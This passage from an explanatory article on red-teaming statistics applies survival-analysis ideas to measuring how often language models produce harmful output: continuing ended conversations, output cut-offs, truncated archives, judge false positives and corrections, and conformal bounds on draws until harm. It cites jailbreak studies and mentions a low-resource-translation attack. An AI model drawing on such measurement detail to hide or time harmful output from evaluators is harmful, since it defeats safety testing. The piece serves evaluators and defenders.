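Tracing works less well when many people can't be found. For *Estimated mortality on HIV treatment among active patients*, Holmes, Sikazwe and colleagues (2018) looked for 2,892 of 28,111 lost patients in Zambia. Tracing raised estimated two-year mortality from 1.9% to 7.0%, but they could not establish whether about a quarter of the patients they looked for were alive or dead. *Correcting for Mortality Among Patients Lost to Follow Up on Antiretroviral Therapy*, a South African study, cautions that the patients tracers find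 may differ from those they miss. It also found that mortality among lost patients increased over time, so tracing results from one period may not apply to others.

### Continuing a random sample of ended conversations

The red-team counterpart is to continue a random sample of the conversations that ended. A developer can switch off the feature that closed the conversation, load the saved transcript and let the attacker carry on. An outside tester with API access to the model may be able to do the same.

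In the example, 4,400 conversations ended at turn 1 or 2 without harm. If the team picks 440 of them at random and continues each to turn 3, we would expect about 23 to produce harm. Each sampled conversation stands for ten, so these represent about 226 harms. Adding the 350 harms already observed gives 576 out of 10,000, so the team recovers the net risk of 5.8% without knowing which conversations were risky.

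The continued conversations add only about 700 turns to the 22,300 in the original campaign. The 95% interval would run from roughly 4.8% to 6.7%, far narrower than Peterson's bounds.

This doesn't contradict Tsiatis's theorem, which assumes that nobody sees what would have happened after the first event. Reopening a conversation provides that information.

A team with good logs can make the sample more efficient. Frangakis and Rubin proposed sampling the lost patients for a study that had no record of when patients dropped out or how their health changed beforehand. Robins, Rotnitzky and Bonetti (2001), in *Discussion of the Frangakis and Rubin Article*, point out that US clinical studies often record both. Red-team logs are usually more like these fuller records. The team could continue one in five of the conversations that looked dangerous when they closed and one in 20 of the rest, with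 weights of 5 and 20.

Some conversations may be impossible to continue, perhaps because the provider has banned the account or a tool the agent was using no longer exists. If this happened to 44 of the 440 sampled conversations, those 44 would represent 440 conversations, or 4.4% of the campaign. If the rest of the sample produced harm at the expected rate, the net risk would lie between about 5.5% and 9.9%, depending on what the missing 44 would have done. That range is still much more useful than one that extends to 47.5%.

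The result applies only to the kind of continuation the team used. If the refusal stays in the transcript, the sample shows what happens when the model declines but the user can keep talking. It doesn't show what would have happened had the model complied, because a refusal in the transcript may make later refusals more likely. Deleting the refusal and resampling that turn measures something else. Starting a fresh conversation with the same request measures the risk from an attacker who restarts, and the result can't be treated as the next turn of the original conversation.

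Reloading a transcript may also change the model's behaviour, for instance if the product adds hidden instructions that the test software leaves out. To check this, the team can reload some conversations that never closed, continue them from an earlier turn, and compare their harm rate with the originals'. The sample should also cover the whole campaign, since the provider may have updated the model or its filters partway through.

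### Is net risk worth estimating?

One objection is that net risk describes a situation users never encounter, because deployed models do refuse. In the example, the cumulative incidence of harm is 3.5% by turn 3, and someone deciding whether to release that exact system needs no other figure for the risk of a single conversation.

Defenders of net risk reply that refusal behaviour changes between versions. Suppose the developer retrains the model so that only 10% of risky conversations end at each turn, as with the others, while the hazard of harm in risky conversations stays at 4%. The cumulative incidence by turn 3 then rises from 3.5% to 5.2%. An analyst who combined the old pooled hazards of harm with the new 10% rate of endings would forecast only 4.0%. Informative endings can therefore also make a forecast of cumulative incidence inaccurate when refusal behaviour changes.

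The reply is right that we need to know what the closed conversations would have led to. But the developer needs the cumulative incidence under the new version, which equals 5.8% only if nothing but harm ends a conversation. The forecast also assumes that retraining does not change the hazard of harm, which is doubtful because the same training shapes both refusals and answers. Testing the new version would be better, and the forecast is mainly useful for deciding whether to build it.

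Attackers do restart after a refusal, which is offered as another argument for net risk, but net risk doesn't measure the effect of restarting. In the example, the net risk for a risky request is 11.5% in one three-turn conversation. An attacker who holds ten independent conversations, each with a 7% chance of ending in harm, has about a 52% chance of succeeding at least once. As before, repeating whole conversations measures that risk directly.

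Net risk is worth estimating mainly when a developer is considering a specific change, such as switching off the feature that closes conversations. The developer can then measure the effect of the change by continuing a random sample of conversations with that feature off.

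## Cut-off outputs, missing records and wrong labels

Continuing a random sample of ended conversations reveals harm that the original runs never reached. But even a perfect sample can give wrong results if responses stop halfway, whole runs are missing from the log, or the judge mislabels outputs.

### Responses that stop at a token limit

Most test software limits the length of a response. Suppose a team collects 10,000 responses, and 4,000 reach the limit unfinished. Of the 6,000 complete responses, 1% are harmful. None of the cut-off responses is harmful yet, but 3% would have become harmful if the model had continued. Without the limit, 60 + 120 = 180 responses would have been harmful, a true rate of 1.8%.

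| What the team does with the 4,000 cut-off responses | Estimated rate |
|---|---|
| Scores them as safe | 0.6% |
| Leaves them out | 1.0% |
| Completes a random 400 and finds 12 harmful | 1.8% |

Leaving out the cut-off responses doesn't help much because length is related to risk. A refusal usually takes a sentence or two, while a detailed answer to a harmful request can run for pages, so the length limit mostly cuts off responses in which the model is complying.

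In the last row, each completed response stands for ten, so the 12 harmful ones represent 120. The 95% interval for the rate is about 1.1% to 2.5%. Without any completions, the team could say only that the rate is between 0.6% and 40.6%.

If time is measured in tokens, a response cut off before any harm appears is right-censored at the limit. The end of a complete safe response is a competing event, because no harm can follow its last token. The censoring is uninformative because the team fixed the limit in advance, and 0.6% is a correct estimate of the probability of harm within the limit, though not for users whose responses run longer.

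To complete a cut-off response, the software has to resume from the exact token where it stopped, with the same settings. Sending the prompt again produces a new response, which may be a short refusal. If all the prompts in the example carried the same risk, replacing each cut-off response with a new, complete one would give 0.6% + 40% × 1.8%, or about 1.3%.

Filters need separate treatment because they stop a response based on its content. If the test covers the whole product, the stop is a competing event, and only the text that reached the user counts. If the test covers the model alone, the stop is informative censoring, and the team has to complete the responses with the filter off.

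### Tests of output length

Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) found in *HarmBench* that the number of tokens generated could change the attack success rate by up to 30%, and that earlier papers had not standardised this number. The effect appeared when they measured success by searching for stock refusal phrases, as some earlier papers had done. A longer response has more room for such phrases, which lowers measured success, but a judge that looks for harmful content may find more of it in a longer response. Mazeika and colleagues chose a limit of 512 tokens so that their own classifier's results would stabilise.

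A later paper, *Jailbreaking for the Average Jane* (2026), found a smaller effect when it compared limits from 256 to 4,096 tokens on 15 models. Success rates did not vary much and were highest at 2,048 tokens. But these models complied with 44% of requests on average even without an attack. A stable rate at that level doesn't rule out a rare harm that appears only late in long responses.

Wang, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks*, measured how often nine models' responses reached the length limit in four kinds of test. On harmful requests, the share of responses that reached it ranged from 0.9% to 22.9%. In all nine models, these responses were less likely to pass the safety check than complete ones, by 8 to 44 percentage points, which is consistent with compliant answers being long.

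Wang and colleagues concluded that cut-offs had little effect on their results. They multiplied the share of cut-off responses by the gap in pass rates and got less than four percentage points in 35 of 36 cases. In the remaining case, a model got stuck repeating stacked accent marks, which a higher limit would not fix.

This product, which they call an upper bound on the error, isn't one if completing the responses would widen the gap. In the 10,000-response example, the judge finds harm in 1% of complete responses and 0% of cut-off ones. The product is 40% of one percentage point, or 0.4 points, but the actual error is 1.2 points. A tolerance of four points is also far too loose for rare harms.

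Short output limits are still common. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) generated one response per prompt in November 2026, with a limit of 512 tokens. *SEMA* (2026) allowed 300 tokens per turn for two models, 500 for a third and 1,000 for a fourth, so differences in results between the models may partly reflect these limits.

The model was a reasoning model, which writes out its working before it answers, and that working counted towards the 1,000-token limit. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to training such models, warns that a response cut off during the working scores zero because it contains no answer. This makes a model look worse on a mathematics test, but safety tests usually count an empty answer as safe, which makes the model look better.

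Cut-off outputs can make up a large share of a sample. *Same question, different history* (2026), which did not test for harm, found that the reasoning model glm-5.1 gave a complete answer in only about 23% of cases under the default settings, compared with about 95% with reasoning switched off. If users will have reasoning switched on, a red team should raise the output limit rather than switch reasoning off, since the model may behave differently without it.

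The judge also needs a rule for unfinished text. *Test-Time Training Undermines Safety Guardrails* (2026) used a set of responses cut at 150 tokens and had to tell its judge not to reject them as invalid for stopping mid-sentence. Without this rule, a judge may discard a response that was already harmful.

### Archives that keep only successes

Some responses never reach the analysis. *TRACE* (2026) collected responses from four reasoning models to 1,993 prompts and removed those with no reasoning or no final answer, leaving 5,000. One response from each model to each prompt would make 7,972, so as many as 37% may be missing. Of the remaining responses, 45% are unsafe, but if 37% are missing, the unsafe share of the full set could be anywhere from 28% to 66%.

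If the number of prompts sent is known, it limits how many outcomes can be missing. An archive that stores only successful attacks provides no such limit, because it doesn't record how many attempts failed. Statisticians call this **right truncation**, meaning that a case enters the data only if its event happened before some cut-off.

In a classic example from 1988, Lagakos, Barraj and De Gruttola analysed records of people who had caught HIV from a blood transfusion and developed AIDS by the middle of 1986. People who were infected but still well were not in the records, and nobody knew how many there were. Someone infected in mid-1984 could appear only if AIDS developed within two years, while someone infected in 1978 could appear even if it took up to eight years. The recorded incubation times were therefore too short on average, and the most recent infections seemed to progress fastest.

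A red team's archive can mislead in the same way. In this example, 3,000 prompts had three different budgets, and harm was equally likely in each block of ten draws.

| Budget | Prompts tried | Harm at draws 1–10 | Harm at draws 11–20 | Harm at draws 21–30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 draws | 1,000 | 100 | | |
| 20 draws | 1,000 | 100 | 100 | |
| 30 draws | 1,000 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The archive records the 600 successes and their budgets, but not the number of prompts tried. Half the successes came in the first ten draws, which makes early harm look much more likely than late harm.

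Lagakos and colleagues corrected for this by working backwards in time. Only prompts with a 30-draw budget could show harm at draws 21 to 30. The archive has 300 successes with that budget, and 200 of them (two-thirds) came by draw 20. Of the 400 successes that came by draw 20 on prompts with a budget of at least 20 draws, half came by draw 10. Multiplying 2/3 by 1/2 gives 1/3, the correct share of harms within 30 draws that occur in the first ten.

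So an analyst can estimate the relative timing and the mix of harm types among the successes, but only up to the longest budget. They cannot estimate the success rate, because the archive would contain the same 600 records if the team had tried 30,000 prompts with a tenth of the risk. Timing also helps little with rare harms, since a risk of one in 10,000 and one of one in a million both spread the first harm almost evenly over 100 draws.

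The "prompts tried" column would solve the problem. With it, the 2,400 prompts that yielded no harm can be treated as ordinary censored cases, and the Kaplan–Meier estimator gives a 30% risk of harm within 30 draws. A team that can't store every failed run should at least record the number of prompts tried for each budget.

### Prompts chosen for their past results

**Left truncation** excludes cases whose event happened before observation began. For example, a patient registry that enrols people six months after diagnosis misses everyone who died before then.

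A team creates left truncation when it removes every prompt that yielded harm in a previous screen. In the earlier mixture, where 10% of prompts carry a 10% risk per draw and the rest almost none, a 20-draw screen lowers the average risk per draw among the remaining prompts from 1.01% to 0.14%.

The standard correction is delayed entry, which counts a prompt as under test only from the draw when it joined the data. A prompt that passed a 20-draw screen enters at draw 21. The analyst can then estimate the probability of surviving to draw 100 given survival to draw 20, but not the risk in the first 20 draws. This works only if the screen used the same model and settings. If an older model did the screening, its draws don't count toward the new model's total, though the selection still affects which prompts remain.

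Selecting prompts for past success has the opposite effect. If a team keeps only the prompts in the mixture that yield harm on their first draw, 99% of those kept are risky, and the archive has a success rate of 100%. On the next draw, only about 10% of them will yield harm, compared with 1.01% of the original prompts.

Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026), researchers at Qualcomm, took prompts that had succeeded once and counted them as successes only if a judge model gave ten harmful verdicts in a row. The success rate was 12 to 24 percentage points lower than with a single verdict. The rate did not fall when the judge's temperature was zero, so the drop came from the judge's randomness.

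Monteuuis and colleagues conclude that single verdicts overstate success. But requiring ten unanimous verdicts is a severe standard, since a response that the judge calls harmful 90% of the time would meet it only 35% of the time. The drop in the success rate under this standard shows that the judge is inconsistent, but not which rate is closer to the truth. They also found that requiring ten successes before a prompt entered the set raised its later success rate by 12 to 30 points. A reported rate can therefore depend substantially on how the prompts were chosen, although their test set had only ten prompts.

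Some screens remove the prompts that matter for rare harms. Wang and colleagues kept a prompt only if at least one of their nine models passed it on 20% to 80% of 40 tries. This suits their purpose of ranking models by ability, but it would almost certainly drop a prompt that every model fails once in 100 draws.

### When most flags are false

A judge can miss a harmful output or flag a safe one. Its **sensitivity** is the share of harmful outputs that it flags, and its **specificity** is the share of safe outputs that it passes. The false-positive rate is one minus the specificity.

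Suppose a judge has 90% sensitivity and a 0.1% false-positive rate, and a model produces harmful output once in 10,000 draws. A million draws contain 100 harmful outputs, of which the judge flags 90. It also flags about 1,000 of the 999,900 safe ones. Only about 8% of the flags are correct, and the measured rate of harmful output is 0.11%, eleven times the true rate.

If sampling stops at the first flag, false alarms become competing events. If all prompts carry equal risk and each has a budget of 1,000 draws, the attack success rate at that budget depends on how the team handles the flags.

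| Procedure | Prompts counted as yielding harm |
|---|---|
| Stop at the first flag and trust it | 66% |
| Stop at the first flag and check it later | 5.5% |
| Check each flag at once and continue if it is false | 8.6% |
| A perfect judge | 9.5% |

Checking the flags after the campaign removes the false successes, but by then false alarms have ended many runs that would have produced harmful output. The remaining gap between 8.6% and 9.5% comes from harmful outputs that the judge missed.

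Nguyen and colleagues give a similar calculation. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of responses, sampling 50 responses per request would produce at least one false success for 39.5% of requests, even if the model never did anything harmful. The calculation assumes the judge's errors are independent. Real errors probably cluster on certain prompts, which would lower the 39.5% but leave some prompts with false flags almost every time.

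In an extreme case from their experiments, an attack that translates requests into languages with little training data succeeded in 144 of 150 attempts when the evaluator only looked for refusal phrases, but in 4 of 150 when a model graded the answers. For one target model, 31 of 50 responses just translated the request back into English, so they contained neither a refusal nor an answer.

### Correcting the measured rate

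If the judge's error rates are known, we can work back from the measured rate to the true one. Let q be the share of outputs flagged and p the true rate of harm. Flags come from harmful outputs that the judge catches and safe ones that it gets wrong, so

q = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity).

Solving for p gives

p = (q + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) traces to a 1978 paper. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends it for model judges and adds confidence intervals. In the example, (0.00109 + 0.999 − 1)/0.899 gives 0.0001, the true rate.

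The correction works there because the example supplies the exact specificity. A real team has to estimate it, for instance by running the judge on 10,000 outputs that people have confirmed as safe. The team should expect ten false alarms, but if it sees nine, the corrected rate is 0.00021, twice the true rate, and if it sees eleven, the corrected rate is negative.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) faced this difficulty when using a model to judge whether pairs of review comments were similar. The model called 3 of 94 dissimilar pairs similar, a false-positive rate of 3.2%. The study set the corrected share to zero whenever the model called fewer than 3.2% of pairs similar. A red team that applied the same correction to a judge with that error rate would report zero harm whenever the judge flagged less than 3.2% of outputs, even if some of those flags were correct.

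The denominator, sensitivity + specificity − 1, is called Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, recommends reporting J because the variance of the corrected rate grows as 1/J². When J is small, the corrected rate can be worse than the uncorrected one. For rare harms, the reliability of the estimate depends on whether the false-positive rate is small compared with the rate of harm, and a high J does not ensure this. The judge in the example has a J of 0.899, yet a single extra false alarm in 10,000 turns the estimate negative.

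Fiedler also warns against using a judge's error rates measured on one model's outputs to correct the results for another model. One judge of biology answers had a J of 0.38 on one model and 0.09 on another. In such cases, the corrected comparison can favour the wrong model with high confidence.

### Checking by hand

When harm is rare, it is safer to have people recheck every flagged output and a random sample of the unflagged ones. In the million-draw example, they would read about 1,090 flagged outputs and find the 90 harmful ones. This removes the false alarms without an estimate of the specificity.

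The misses are harder to count. About ten harmful outputs remain among nearly 999,000 unflagged ones, so a random sample of 10,000 will probably contain none. By the rule of three, the judge could then have missed up to 300, and the total would be between 90 and 390 per million. Lowering the upper bound on misses to ten would take about 300,000 labels. Sampling more heavily from outputs with high judge scores makes people more likely to find some misses, but it doesn't tighten the bound for low-scoring outputs.

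In *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025), two safety experts relabelled a stratified random sample of 270 responses, most of them harmful. Of the judge's harmful labels, 94.4% were correct, but the judge had missed 26 harmful responses. The paper reports a false-negative rate of 9.6%, which is 26 divided by all 270 responses. Dividing by only the roughly 195 harmful responses gives about 13%. The published false-positive rate of 3.7% also uses all 270 responses as the denominator, and using only the safe responses again gives about 13%. A judge that wrongly flags 13% of safe responses would be almost useless for a harm that occurs once in 10,000 draws, because nearly all of its flags would be false.

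Rechecking only the responses a judge flagged doesn't show how many harmful ones it missed. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports human labels for 6,642 responses that one judge had flagged, from five attacks on four models. Only 1,437 (22%) were harmful. On a balanced subset, four other judges did little better than chance. But the first judge had filtered out most of the obvious refusals, so these results measure performance on difficult cases, not on a whole campaign.

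When the researchers multiplied each attack's measured success rate by the share of its flags that were real, the attack with the highest measured rate on one model had the lowest adjusted rate. They advise collecting several flags per request before counting a success. If 22% of flags are real and flags are independent, five flags give a 71% chance that at least one is real. However, flags on the same request are often wrong for the same reason, so it is better to read them than to rely on how many there are.

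### Different judges, same responses

Wan and colleagues measured how much the choice of evaluator matters by running eight evaluators on the same 2,080 responses, which came from 520 harmful requests, two attacks and two older Llama models. One researcher labelled the 1,040 responses from one attack and counted 48 as harmful. On those 1,040 responses, the measured success rate for a single model ranged from 1.9% to 7.7% depending on the evaluator. The human labels gave 4.2% for one model and 5.0% for the other.

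For four evaluators, the published counts are enough to work out how many flags were real.

| Evaluator | Harmful responses caught (of 48) | False alarms (of 992) | Share of flags that were real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal-phrase matching | 41 | 27 | 60% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 45 | 20 | 69% |
| HarmBench classifier | 27 | 6 | 82% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 13 | 45 | 22% |

These shares apply when about 5% of responses are harmful. If one response in 10,000 were harmful and the error rates stayed the same, about one in 200 of Llama Guard 3's flags would be correct, and about one in 100 of the HarmBench classifier's.

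The HarmBench classifier's low sensitivity here is surprising, because Mazeika and colleagues reported that it agreed with human labels 93% of the time. They measured agreement on 600 responses, chosen so that the classifier labelled half of them harmful and half safe. That figure doesn't show how many of the errors were misses and how many were false alarms, or how the classifier will perform when nearly every response is safe. The two studies also defined harm differently.

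The choice of evaluator also changed which model appeared weaker. The attack succeeded on 4.4% of requests to Llama 2 and 1.9% of requests to Llama 3 according to the HarmBench classifier, but on 3.5% and 7.7% according to OpenAI Moderation. The human labels showed little difference between the two models. The HarmBench classifier missed 16 of Llama 3's 26 harmful responses, mostly fake news and similar misinformation, while OpenAI Moderation flagged many of Llama 3's refusals because they mentioned weapons.

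These counts also illustrate Fiedler's warning. Pooling the HarmBench classifier's errors over both models and applying the Rogan–Gladen correction gives rates of 6.9% for Llama 2 and 2.4% for Llama 3. The false gap between the models grows from 2.5 to 4.5 percentage points because the classifier flagged 77% of Llama 2's harmful responses but only 38% of Llama 3's.

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) describes an earlier case in which changing the judge reversed which of two models appeared more vulnerable to an attack. Under a rule-based judge, the attack succeeded 24% of the time on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With ChatGPT as the judge, the rates were 64% and 36%.

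Not all of these differences are errors. Wan and colleagues point out that some evaluators count any response that doesn't refuse, while others require content that could plausibly cause harm. Their own labels come from one person applying one definition. The threshold also affects the result. On one five-point scale, counting scores of 3 or more gave a success rate of 4.6%, while counting only the top score gave 1.3%. Human checks can correct a judge's errors only after the team has decided what the judge should measure.

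### Harm recorded under the wrong type

A judge can also recognise that a response is harmful but assign it the wrong type of harm. The total risk is then correct, but part of one type's cumulative incidence moves to another. Similarly, if a doctor records a cancer death as a heart disease death, overall mortality doesn't change, but cancer mortality looks lower and heart disease mortality looks higher.

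The earlier example of 10,000 conversations had 438 cases of harm A and 657 of harm B. Suppose the judge labels 10% of B cases as A and 5% of A cases as B. The recorded counts are then

A: 0.95 × 438 + 0.10 × 657 = 482,

B: 0.05 × 438 + 0.90 × 657 = 613.

The recorded incidence of A is 4.8% instead of the true 4.4%. If new safety training halved the number of B cases and left the true number of A cases at 438, the recorded count of A would fall from 482 to 449, and the training would seem to have reduced both harms.

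Labeling errors distort the counts of rare types most. If a campaign finds 1,000 insults and 20 sets of weapon instructions, and the judge labels 5% of the insults as weapon instructions and everything else correctly, the campaign will record 70 sets of weapon instructions. If the error rates are known, an analyst can solve two equations for the true counts. This extends the Rogan–Gladen correction for a single rate, and it is unstable in the same way when one type is rare. Having people recheck every case labeled as the rare type is usually more reliable.

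A judge can also get the type of harm wrong when its list of harms has gaps. OpenAI Moderation has no category for misinformation, and 23 of its 35 misses in Wan and colleagues' study were responses to misinformation requests. In another case, a model answered a request for fake news with an absurd story about pirates. OpenAI Moderation and Llama Guard 3 both flagged it as violence, while two other evaluators treated it as parody.

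A change of judge can therefore look like a change in the model. Health statisticians have the same problem when a new edition of the International Classification of Diseases comes into use, so they code one set of death certificates under both editions. A red team can likewise run the old and new judges on one saved set of responses before comparing this year's harms with last year's.

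## Setting sampling limits in advance and computing calibrated bounds

Even with a perfect judge, a team must decide when to stop sampling each prompt. A hospital has little control over how long it can follow each patient, because patients move away or stop attending, and the analyst can only estimate how likely each one was to stay. Such estimates can be badly wrong, as they were at the HIV clinics. A red team can set each prompt's limit with a random number generator, so it knows the exact probability of every limit.

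Davidov and colleagues, who presented their method at the AISTATS conference in May 2026, use this knowledge to compute a **lower predictive bound**, a number of draws that a new prompt's time to harmful output will reach or exceed with a stated probability. With a 90% target, about nine in ten new prompts should produce no harmful output before the draw given by their bound. Computing the bound for a new prompt takes one call to a prediction model and no sampling, so a product could apply stronger checks to prompts with low bounds or limit how often a user can regenerate a response.

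### Where the method comes from

Conformal prediction adjusts the output of any prediction model to reach a target error rate, using the model's errors on held-out cases. The standard version requires a known outcome for every held-out case. *Conformalized Survival Analysis* (Candès, Lei and Ren, 2021) extended the method to censored data and applied it to data from COVID-19 patients.

A simple way to get a valid lower bound is to treat the recorded time as the true one, since the true time is never shorter. But this bound can be far too low. If patients leave a study at nine times the rate at which they die, and both rates are constant, the bound is a tenth of what it should be. Candès and colleagues proved that no method can avoid this problem in general without further knowledge, such as how the censoring works.

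The method assumes that the analyst knows how long each patient could have been followed, including those who died, for example the time from admission to the day of the analysis. It keeps only patients whose possible follow-up reached a cut-off, and weights each by one over the probability of reaching it.

A single cut-off works poorly when follow-up varies. If half the patients could be followed for ten years and half for one, a five-year cut-off discards half the data, and a one-year cut-off gives needlessly low bounds for the first half. *Conformalized survival analysis with adaptive cutoffs* (Gui, Hore and colleagues, 2022) lets the cut-off vary from case to case. The single and adaptive cut-off methods both still need a good estimate of either the censoring probabilities or the survival times. Davidov and colleagues avoid this requirement by choosing the censoring probabilities themselves.

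### The calibration step by step

The team first splits its prompts into a training set and a calibration set. On the training set, it fits a model that predicts quantiles of T from the text of a prompt. The quantile at level τ is the draw by which harm will have occurred with probability τ. For independent draws with a predicted risk of p,

q(τ) = ln(1 − τ) / ln(1 − p), rounded up.

With p = 0.001, the 10% quantile is 106 draws. This would be a 90% bound if the predictions were perfect. Because they never are, the team uses the calibration set to find a quantile level that does give a 90% bound.

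Before sampling calibration prompt i, the team draws a random limit Cᵢ. It then samples until the first harm or the limit. To test a candidate level τ, it uses only the prompts whose limit was at least as long as the candidate bound qᵢ(τ), and gives each the weight

wᵢ(τ) = 1 / P(Cᵢ ≥ qᵢ(τ)).

With n calibration prompts, the estimated error is

error(τ) = (1/n) × the sum of wᵢ(τ) over prompts where Cᵢ ≥ qᵢ(τ) and harm came before draw qᵢ(τ).

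Prompt i enters the sum with probability 1/wᵢ and has weight wᵢ when it does, so the estimate is correct on average. The team picks the largest τ for which the estimated error is within the target at τ and at every lower level. The bound for a new prompt is its predicted quantile at the chosen τ.

This method works even if draws from one prompt influence each other, as in a conversation, provided that the sampling limit does not depend on those draws. A poor prediction model makes the bounds less useful, but calibration still controls the error rate.

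### Choosing the limits

Drawing the limits from a geometric distribution whose mean is the average budget per prompt is simple, but such limits rarely reach a long bound. With a mean of 100 draws, a limit reaches 500 only 0.7% of the time, which gives a weight of about 150. The team could instead set each prompt's limit to 500 with probability one in five and to zero otherwise. This still uses at most 100 draws per prompt on average, but the weight is only 5.

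Davidov and colleagues use this all-or-nothing design. Let fᵢ be the longest bound the team wants to test on prompt i, capped at some maximum M, and let πᵢ be the probability of running the prompt to fᵢ. They choose the probabilities that minimise the average weight,

(1/n) × (1/π₁ + 1/π₂ + … + 1/πₙ),

while keeping the expected number of draws, π₁f₁ + π₂f₂ + … + πₙfₙ, within the total budget B.

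Raising πᵢ slightly reduces the sum of the weights in proportion to 1/πᵢ² and costs draws in proportion to fᵢ. At the best allocation, the reduction per draw is equal for all prompts that are not already certain to run, so

πᵢ = c/√fᵢ, or 1 if that is smaller,

with c set to use up the budget. A prompt that needs four times as many draws is run half as often.

### A calibration with ten prompts

Suppose a team wants 80% bounds and has ten calibration prompts. For prompts 1 to 5, the model predicts 10%, 20% and 35% quantiles of 10, 20 and 40 draws. Prompts 6 to 10 look safer, with predicted quantiles of 40, 80 and 160 draws at the same levels.

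Running every prompt to its longest bound would take up to 1,000 draws, but the budget is 600. The formula gives a probability of 1 for the first five prompts and 0.5 for the others, so the expected number of draws is at most 5 × 40 + 5 × 0.5 × 160 = 600. The weights are therefore 1 and 2. In this example, the random choice selects prompts 6 and 8.

| Prompt | Limit | First harm | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
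| 1 | 40 | Draw 14 | 1 |
| 3 | 40 | Draw 31 | 1 |
| 2, 4, 5 | 40 | None | 1 |
| 6 | 160 | None | 2 |
| 8 | 160 | Draw 95 | 2 |
| 7, 9, 10 | 0 | Not run | – |

At the 10% level, the candidate bounds are 10 and 40, and no prompt produced harm before its bound, so the estimated error is zero. At the 20% level, the bounds are 20 and 80, and only prompt 1 produced harm before its bound, so the estimate is 1/10, or 10%. At the 35% level, prompts 1, 3 and 8 all produced harm before their bounds, so the estimate is (1 + 1 + 2)/10, or 40%.

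Of these levels, 20% is the largest within the 20% target. A new prompt gets a bound of 20 draws if it resembles the first five prompts and 80 if it resembles the others. The full method also checks the levels in between.

Ten prompts are far too few in practice. If prompt 6 had produced harm at draw 70, the estimated error at the 20% level would have risen from 10% to 30%, and the bounds would have fallen to 10 and 40.

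### The guarantee and its slack

Let α be the target error, γ the largest possible weight and δ the accepted chance that the calibration sample is misleading. Davidov and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the share of new prompts that reach their bound is at least

1 − α − √[(2γ² + 5) × ln(1/δ) / n].

The square root is the slack. It grows with γ because one early harm with weight 10 changes the estimate as much as ten early harms with weight 1. With δ = 5%, it takes these values:

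| Largest weight | Slack with 20,000 calibration prompts | Prompts needed for a slack of 5 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2 points | 8,400 |
| 2 | 4.4 points | 15,600 |
| 10 | 17.5 points | 246,000 |

The slack covers the worst case, and the usual error is smaller. If every calibration prompt has the same probability e of failing before its bound, the variance of the estimated error is

(e × average weight − e²) / n.

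With 1,000 prompts and e = 10%, the standard error is 1.4 percentage points when the average weight is 2 and 3.1 percentage points when it is 10.

Keeping the weights small also limits how long the bounds can be. The largest weight is at most nM/B, so to guarantee a maximum weight of γ, a team has to cap its bounds at γ times the average budget per prompt. For a harm with a one-in-a-million risk per draw, the ideal 90% bound is about 105,000 draws. With γ = 2, a bound that long requires an average budget of more than 50,000 draws per prompt. The method is therefore better suited to moderately rare harms than to extremely rare ones.

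### What the experiments found

Davidov and colleagues first tested the method on 100,000 synthetic prompts with known risks. For 90% of them the risk per draw was between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000, and for the rest it was between one in a million and one in 100,000. They used 45% of the prompts for training, 45% for calibration and 10% for testing, with average calibration budgets of 10 to 1,200 draws per prompt.

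The uncalibrated predictions missed the 90% coverage target. Calibration with geometric limits (the naive method) gave coverage far below 90% at small budgets and above it at large ones. The optimised limits kept coverage close to 90% with the least variation over 20 runs. The bounds increased with the budget and approached those from a model given the true quantiles.

The second test used 99,442 sentence openings from RealToxicityPrompts, a data set for measuring toxic output. Llama 3.2 1B, a small model, completed the sentences, and an automatic classifier called Detoxify labelled the completions. The experiment required about 30 million responses.

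| Method | Coverage on RealToxicityPrompts (target 90%) | Bounds |
|---|---|---|
| Uncalibrated | Above target | Needlessly low |
| Naive | Below target at small budgets, with high variance | Unreliable at small budgets |
| Optimised | Near 90% at every budget, with low variance | Longer as the budget grew, passing the uncalibrated ones |

The uncalibrated model erred in opposite directions in the two tests, so a team can't correct its errors with a standard safety margin. The evidence for the optimised limits is encouraging but narrow, because Davidov and colleagues tested only one small language model and had to devise the competing methods themselves, as none existed.

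The calibration budget also leaves out most of the computation a new system requires. Training the prediction model took 500 responses for each of about 49,700 prompts, or nearly 25 million in total. Calibration at the largest budget took less than two hours on four graphics processors.

### Where the bounds can fail

The guarantee applies to average coverage over all prompts. If 90% of prompts reach their bounds 95% of the time and the riskiest 10% do so only 45% of the time, overall coverage is still 90%. Davidov and colleagues warn against picking out prompts with especially low or high bounds and assuming 90% coverage among them. A team that knows in advance which group matters, such as prompts about weapons, can calibrate on that group alone, though with fewer prompts and more slack.

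Like the forecasts of the riskiest prompt, the guarantee assumes that new prompts come from the same distribution as the tested ones. A bound calibrated on ordinary sentence openings may not hold for prompts written to defeat a model's safeguards.

The bound also describes the first output that the judge flags, which may not be the first harmful one. If the judge wrongly flags 0.1% of safe outputs, a prompt that never yields harm still has a 10% chance of a flag within about 106 draws, so its 90% bound can't be much higher than that. A judge that misses half of all harmful outputs roughly doubles the bound for a rare harm.

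### Changing the limit during a run

The method requires the limit to be independent of T given the prompt. A tester who changes the limit after reading the responses breaks this condition, because those responses may also predict harm.

Suppose a team starts 1,000 conversations. At turn 1, the model partly complies in 500 of them and firmly refuses in the other 500, but leaves the conversation open. The risk of harm at turn 2 is 20% after partial compliance and 2% after a refusal, so the true overall risk is 11%. To save money, the team continues all the partly compliant conversations but only a random fifth of those with a refusal.

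The 600 continued conversations contain 102 harms, 100 after partial compliance and 2 after a refusal, which gives a rate of 17%. Weighting every conversation by 1,000/600, which would be right if continuation did not depend on the response, also gives 17%. The correct weights are 1 after partial compliance and 5 after a refusal, which give (100 + 2 × 5)/1,000, or 11%.

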